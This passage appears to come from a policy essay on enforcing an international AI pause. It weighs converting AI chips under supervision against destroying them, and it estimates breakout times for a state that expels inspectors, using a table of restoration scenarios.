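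The CFE parties also needed consensus to change their lists, and they added two old tanks in the first two years. Slow decisions did little harm because tanks changed slowly. With AI, a veto could keep a use on the permitted list after new models had made it dangerous. It would be safer for each permission to expire after, say, six months unless the parties renewed it, so that a deadlock would end the permission.

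### The case for converting chips and the case for destroying them

The economic argument for conversion is stronger for chips than it was for tanks. A surplus T-55 was worth perhaps $10,000 and worked poorly as a bulldozer. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would have cost roughly $3 billion. Converted chips could keep doing the civilian work their owners bought them for.

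That value should also make it easier to get states to agree. Under the MIRI draft, members could keep using and buying chips under supervision, while non-members would have trouble buying them, which gives states a reason to join. If the chips had to be destroyed, states would lose both the chips and the services that depend on them. Destruction would also be permanent, so states might refuse it if they were unsure how great the danger was or how long a pause should last.

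The last of these arguments is weaker for a long pause. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, and Scher and colleagues think that a halt might have to last for decades, by which time the preserved chips would be obsolete. Conversion would still have supplied hospitals and businesses with AI in the meantime, but resuming large-scale training would depend on chip factories.

The main argument for destroying the chips is that it would prevent a quick breakout. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled both the chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Destroying only the chips would delay a country much less, because the factories could replace them. The supply chain therefore matters at least as much as the existing stock, and the MIRI draft would allow limits on new production.

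Destruction would also require less monitoring. Inspectors would certify the scrap once and would not have to watch the chips or debate what counts as inference. They would still have to search for hidden chips, and any they missed would matter more than under conversion. A state with 10,000 secret H100s has a modest advantage over rivals with millions of supervised chips, but an enormous one over rivals with none.

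The third argument concerns intrusion. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies might refuse to admit inspectors. The gateway and secure facility would keep most data from the inspectors, and the MIRI draft allows less invasive checks at sensitive sites, although other states might consider that unfair. An owner who valued secrecy most could destroy the chips instead.

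Scher and colleagues decided that a longer breakout time was not clearly worth the loss of all AI chips. That judgement relies on their belief that states can track chips and verify their use. This belief is reasonable for well-monitored sites running limited models, but much less so for general models that can help with AI research. States could also convert a fixed number of chips and destroy the rest, as they did with weapons under the CFE Treaty.

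### A breakout example

Suppose a state expels the inspectors from its data centre and tries to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit. Its breakout time is:

time to restore the chips + operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each)

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, an H100 performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the 100,000 chips would need about 12 days for the run. The restoration times in the table are illustrative assumptions, because nobody has tried to restore converted chips on this scale.

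| Type of conversion | Time to restore | Training run | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| External limiters on the links | 3 days | 12 days | 15 days |
| Firmware lock that engineers know how to defeat | 30 days | 12 days | 42 days |
| Damaged circuit boards that need replacing | 180 days | 12 days | 192 days |

If the other states noticed within a day and took 30 days to respond, they would be too late to stop the run at the site with external limiters. They would have 11 days to spare with the firmware lock, and more than five months with the damaged boards. If they took 60 days to respond, only the damaged boards would give them enough time.

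The number of chips matters as much as the type of conversion. With 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, the run would take 117 days, so even the site with external limiters would have a breakout time of 120 days. Destroying nine-tenths of the chips and putting simple limiters on the rest would therefore give the other states more time than putting firmware locks on all of them.

If the state had destroyed all its declared chips but hidden 1,000, the same run would take more than three years. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take only 117 days.

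These estimates assume efficient training with low-precision arithmetic. At the slower speed used earlier to calculate the effect of licences, each run would take two and a half times as long. But a state that already had a powerful model and only wanted to improve it might need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three hours.

For this reason, *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* suggests deleting the most capable models as well as limiting chips. By its rough estimate, a pause that permitted a less capable model could allow twice as many chips for the same breakout time. But deletion would be hard to verify, because a one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive.
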